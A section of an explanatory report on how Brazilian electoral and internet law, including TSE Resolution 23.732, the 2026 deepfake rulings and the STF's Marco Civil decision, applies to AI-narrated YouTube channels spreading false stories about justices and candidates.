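These cases make the criticism plausible, but they are a biased sample because journalists write about channels that they or the government have exposed. When YouTube closes a similar channel that nobody has reported on, the closure usually goes unreported too. A fair test would compare how long similar channels stayed online with and without outside attention. That would require removal dates and reasons, which YouTube does not publish for individual channels.

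Some Brazilian politicians complain instead that YouTube restricts too much. Senator Eduardo Girão called a hearing on falling audiences for right-wing channels and possible violations of free expression. The Senado Federal's minutes list five journalists and broadcasters as participants, but nobody from YouTube. In another Senado Federal transcript, a speaker complained that YouTube had limited two videos by the broadcaster Auri Verde about an STF ruling on drug possession. The speaker suspected YouTube of causing Auri Verde's audience to fall because the broadcaster's programming had not changed. This is weak evidence, since viewers' interests can also change.

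Court secrecy makes both complaints harder to check. Indicator reported in 2024 that removal requests from the STF and TSE are confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell whether YouTube removed a channel under its own rules or on a judge's orders. When YouTube enforces its own rules, it emails the channel's owner saying what it removed and which policy the material broke. It could publish those reasons without revealing any court order.

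## Which Brazilian rules applied

Brazilian courts could cut off a channel's income, and the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) had done so before Aos Fatos investigated the AI-narrated channels. In 2024 the TSE added rules on AI in elections, but these often don't cover false stories about justices.

### Orders to stop payments

On 16 August 2021 Justice Luis Felipe Salomão, then in charge of electoral investigations at the TSE, ordered five platforms to stop paying channels and profiles that had spread false claims about Brazil's voting machines. Fourteen of these were YouTube channels. The order, part of the TSE's *Inquérito Administrativo 0600371-71.2021.6.00.0000*, covered advertising income, paid memberships and viewers' donations. The platforms had to send the money to a court account and report each channel's earnings within 20 days, so a court can obtain payment records that reporters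 lack.

The Federal Police had requested the order, arguing that provocative attacks on institutions brought in more views and donations, and that the channels earned more by repeating one another's claims. Salomão agreed, reasoning that stopping payments would remove the incentive without preventing anyone from publishing. That is mostly right, but the order also stopped income from the channels' accurate videos, and a channel that pays its staff from advertising may well publish less. Salomão issued the order on a preliminary reading of the evidence.

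In October 2022 Justice Benedito Gonçalves, who by then held the same post, suspended payments to the YouTube channels Brasil Paralelo, Foco do Brasil, Folha Política and Dr. News until 31 October, the day after the presidential runoff. He also barred Brasil Paralelo from releasing a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Jair Bolsonaro until 31 October. The full court upheld the order by four votes to three. The dissenters objected that banning an unreleased film was prior censorship.

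These orders named particular channels, so an operator could open a new one and still earn money from it. That same month, the TSE adopted a more general rule, Resolution 23.714. *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024* (Leite and Azeredo, 2025) explains that the resolution banned false claims that affected the integrity of elections and gave platforms two hours to obey a removal order. The resolution was in force throughout 2023, but an invented story about a justice's private quarrels would not have broken it.

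### The 2024 election rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) adopted its first detailed rules on AI in February 2024, ahead of that October's municipal elections. Its *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) added articles to Resolution 23.610 of 2019, which regulates election propaganda.

Article 9º-B requires a notice on propaganda that uses AI to create, replace, combine or alter images or sounds. The notice must state that the content is fabricated or manipulated and name the technology used. Videos must include it at the start of the audio and as a mark on screen. Quality adjustments, logos and customary montages of candidates beside their supporters are exempt. Because a generic synthetic voice is a sound made with AI, the rule covers narration that YouTube's altered-content label does not.

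Article 9º-C contains two bans. The first covers fabricated or manipulated content that spreads "notoriously untrue" or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance of an election or the integrity of the electoral process. The second, the deepfake ban, covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person to help or harm a candidacy, even if the person consents.

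Read literally, "fictitious person" could include an invented announcer, and the ban would then cover any AI narration that helped or harmed a candidate. But this reading would leave the labelling rule with little purpose, because candidates could not use even a labelled synthetic voice.

Breaking either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and a candidate can lose their registration or office for it. If the operator is not a candidate, a court can fine them R$5,000 to R$30,000 under Article 57-D of the Elections Law. The same article forbids anonymity in online campaigning, but the TSE's rules treat a post as anonymous only if the platform's records cannot identify its author, so the article does not outlaw faceless channels.

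Article 9º-D requires platforms to act without waiting for a court order. When they detect or receive a report of false content that could affect the integrity of the electoral process, they must immediately stop its promotion, monetisation and circulation, and investigate the accounts involved. In 2021 and 2022 the court had named each channel that was to lose its payments, whereas Article 9º-D made ending payments for such content a general duty.

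During the electoral period, Article 9º-E makes platforms jointly liable if they do not immediately remove certain content, including false claims about voting and AI-made material without the required notice.

### Two false stories under the rules

In a hypothetical video from March 2025, with no election under way, a synthetic voice announces over genuine photographs that police have arrested Justice Alexandre de Moraes. Article 3º-C extends the labelling rule and the two bans to "political-electoral" content published outside campaigns. Article 27-A defines that term as content about elections, parties, elected offices and their holders, candidates, government proposals, bills, political rights and other electoral matters, but it does not mention judges.

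The operator could therefore argue that the video needed no label. The deepfake ban would not apply because the story neither helps nor harms a candidacy, and the ban on fabricated content applies only when the content poses a risk to an election. YouTube would not be liable under Article 9º-E either, since that article applies only during the electoral period.

A court might still disagree, because Article 27-A gives its definition "for the purposes of" that article, and a judge could interpret the term more broadly in Article 3º-C. The date and wording of the story could also matter. In March 2024 Moraes was president of the TSE, and a video claiming that his arrest would cancel that year's elections would clearly concern the electoral process.

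If the same voice had falsely announced in September 2024 that a candidate for mayor had withdrawn, a court would probably have treated the video as propaganda, because it discouraged people from voting for that candidate. Without a notice disclosing the use of AI, the video would have broken Article 9º-B. Even with a notice, it would have broken the first ban in Article 9º-C, because the story was demonstrably false and could have made supporters switch their votes. Article 10 separately prohibits using technology to fabricate audio or video that spreads false facts about candidates.

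Once YouTube knew about the video, it would have to stop payments for it and take it down, and it could be liable for leaving an unlabelled version online. The deepfake ban is the least certain to apply, because the narrator does not imitate the candidate.

### How regional courts applied the rules

Leite and Azeredo searched the rulings of Brazil's regional electoral courts for "inteligência artificial" and found 310 panel decisions from March to December 2024. Some of these rulings did not discuss the new articles, and the search excluded decisions by single judges, so the total is not a count of violations.

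The eight cases in the paper mostly involved WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook, and the paper does not mention YouTube in any of them. The case closest to an AI-narrated news channel came from Icatu, in the state of Maranhão. Someone had used AI to make a fake bulletin in which the television presenter William Bonner announced that local councillors, missing for more than three years, had been found. The regional court treated it as a joke and allowed it. A false report of a candidate's withdrawal, read in a sober voice, would be much harder to defend as a joke.

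The same court was stricter about a video that used AI-generated voices to make politicians in Santa Luzia appear to confess to belonging to a corrupt gang. It accepted that legal professionals might find the editing crude, but the town had 45,160 voters with varied levels of education, and the court thought the video could damage a candidate and the election.

Courts also considered how far a video had spread. In Sergipe, judges accepted that someone had faked a candidate's praise for a rival, but found no violation because nothing showed that the video had circulated widely on WhatsApp. In Maranhão, an open WhatsApp group with more than 700 members was enough. Wide circulation should be easier to prove on YouTube, where anyone can watch a public video and see its view count.

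Regional courts disagreed about whether expert evidence was needed. In Pernambuco, a lower court had fined two people R$20,000 over manipulated videos. They argued that an expert needed to establish who had made them, but the regional court rejected this because screenshots showed that the two had shared the videos and the voice manipulation was obvious. In Minas Gerais, the regional court overturned a judgment against a council candidate because no expert had examined the audio. The overturned penalties included a R$50,000 fine and eight years of ineligibility.

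A convincing synthetic announcer could therefore make a labelling violation hard to prove, even when election records show that the story is false.

### Platform liability outside elections

For the story about Moraes's arrest, the more important law is the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Under its Article 19, a platform was generally liable for harm caused by a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove that post. In 2023 and 2024, Moraes could have sued over the video, but YouTube would not normally have owed damages for leaving it online before a judge ordered its removal.

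In June 2025 the STF held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights well enough. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they fail to remove it after a notice, even without a court order. For certain grave offences, including serious attacks on democracy, they can be liable for systemic failures to prevent the content from spreading. The ruling applies only to later events and leaves the electoral rules in place.

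The court kept the old rule for offences against a person's honour, such as defamation. A false report of an arrest would probably fall into that category, so YouTube would still not be liable until it disobeyed a court order. But once a court has found a post unlawful, platforms must remove copies of it when notified. That would help Moraes if the operator uploaded the same accusation again, but not if the operator invented a different crime the next day.

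The ruling also presumes that platforms are liable for illegal content in advertisements and paid promotions or spread by bot networks. A monetised video is probably not covered, because the advertiser pays to show its own advertisement, not to promote the false story.

A separate AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would regulate AI systems according to their risks. It was not in force during the Aos Fatos investigation. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special commission began examining it in 2025. The Senate's version would require systems that generate synthetic content to include an identifier of its origin, which could help investigators prove that a voice was synthetic.

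### Rules for the 2026 election

The TSE tightened its rules before the October 2026 general election. Richter's *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (2026) reported that the court unanimously banned posting certain AI-modified content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. Justice Dias Toffoli called this period "technological silence" in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

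According to O Popular, the ban covers new content made or altered with AI that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or "public person", even if it is labeled. A justice is a public person, so this wording could apply to an AI-narrated video that showed Moraes's photograph or invented a quotation from him. But Richter described the rules as applying to candidates and parties, so it is unclear whether they would cover a channel with no link to either.

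The TSE also changed Article 9º-E, which already made platforms liable for AI content without the required label. Platforms are now also liable for AI content that the resolution prohibits, so a label no longer protects a platform that leaves a banned deepfake online. Another change requires judges who suspend a profile to state how long the suspension will last. A companion text from the TSE (2026) classifies unlawful AI content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, abuse of political and economic power.

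The judges then disagreed about what a deepfake was. In the case of a candidate who used AI to make Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appear to support him, the TSE (2026) ruling held that faking the content for electoral purposes was enough, even without proof that it could mislead voters.

On 25 August, Justice André Mendonça proposed a narrower test for deepfakes while ordering the removal of an AI-made video of the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro (Crítica, *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE*, 2026). To separate deepfakes from other synthetic content, only audio and video realistic enough to create a false impression of authenticity would count (Fonseca, *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*, 2026). The full court still had to consider the proposal (Jornal de Brasília, *André Mendonça propõe critérios para definir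 deepfake nas eleições de 2026*, 2026).

A week later, the TSE adopted a similar test. In *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*, Coura (2026) reported that most of the justices required a degree of realism. The case concerned a video, shown at a Liberal Party convention, in which an AI version of Jair Bolsonaro endorsed his son Flávio for president. A rival federation led by the Workers' Party asked for urgent action against the video, and the court refused by four votes to three. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), a deepfake must now be realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording and must aim to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements.

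The court also voted five to two to limit the deepfake ban to electoral propaganda. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3º-C, which had extended the ban to political-electoral content outside campaigns. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 election cases.

Both decisions make it harder to apply the ban to an AI-narrated channel. A generic voice narrating photographs does not simulate a recording of Moraes, and a story about his arrest is not obviously propaganda for or against a candidate. The labelling rule and the ban on fabricated content are more useful against these videos, at least when the story is about an election.

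### Disputes over judges' powers

Observatorio Legislativo CELE's *Judicial activism or democratic safeguard?* sets out some critics' objection that the TSE should not be writing these rules, because a court's resolutions should not create new law. The TSE relies on the Electoral Code and the Elections Law, which authorise it to issue instructions for elections. But Article 105 of the Elections Law bars these instructions from restricting rights or creating new penalties, so the objection has some force when a resolution adds a ban that Congress never passed.

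The TSE consults the public. It published its 2026 proposals in draft and held hearings on them in February, according to Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression group not named after the Marco Civil article. In December 2023, the STF upheld the TSE's 2022 disinformation resolution. This settled the resolution's legal standing, though critics can point to the overlap in membership between the two courts.

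Another concern is that platforms will remove lawful videos to avoid liability. Leite and Azeredo imagine a candidate who falsely claims that an embarrassing old recording is an AI fake. A platform that must act immediately may delete the recording before the person who posted it can respond. They suggest giving that person 12 or 24 hours to reply in unclear cases. The delay would protect genuine recordings, but if a false report that a candidate had withdrawn appeared the day before the vote, it could do much of its damage in that time.

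In a 2026 ruling, Brazil's electoral court (TSE) ordered the removal of one post and barred anyone from republishing it without the required AI notice, but refused broader automatic blocking. The court distinguished political criticism, which expresses a judgement, from factual accusations, which need at least some basis in reality. Under that test, calling Moraes a tyrant would be criticism, while announcing his arrest would be a factual claim.

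Because some removal orders are secret, it is difficult to tell how consistently judges apply such limits. In April 2024 the US House Judiciary Committee published confidential orders that Moraes and the TSE had sent to the social network X, many of which gave no reasons for blocking the accounts. The STF replied that these were only instructions to the platform, and that the people affected could read the full decisions. Those people can use the decisions to prepare an appeal, but outsiders without access to them cannot compare how the court treats different channels.

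Resolution 23.732 addresses part of this problem. Its Article 9º-G requires a public database of TSE decisions that order or refuse the removal of false content affecting the electoral process. However, the article exempts legally confidential cases and does not cover the STF's orders.

Critics also object to the STF ruling on speech about its own members. Toffoli, then its president, opened the Fake News Inquiry without a request from prosecutors, which critics say made the court victim, investigator and judge. In June 2020 the STF upheld the inquiry by ten votes to one, relying on internal rules that allow it to investigate offences against the court.

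The majority tried to protect ordinary speech by excluding journalism and internet posts, unless they were part of a scheme to finance and spread content on a mass scale. The operator of one AI-narrated channel could argue that its videos were ordinary posts, but a network funded by its own advertising revenue might look more like such a scheme. The STF would decide whether the videos were ordinary posts or part of a scheme, even if they were about its own justices.

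A justice can avoid some of this conflict by suing in an ordinary civil court, where another judge would make the first decision. That could take longer, giving the operator time to publish more invented stories.
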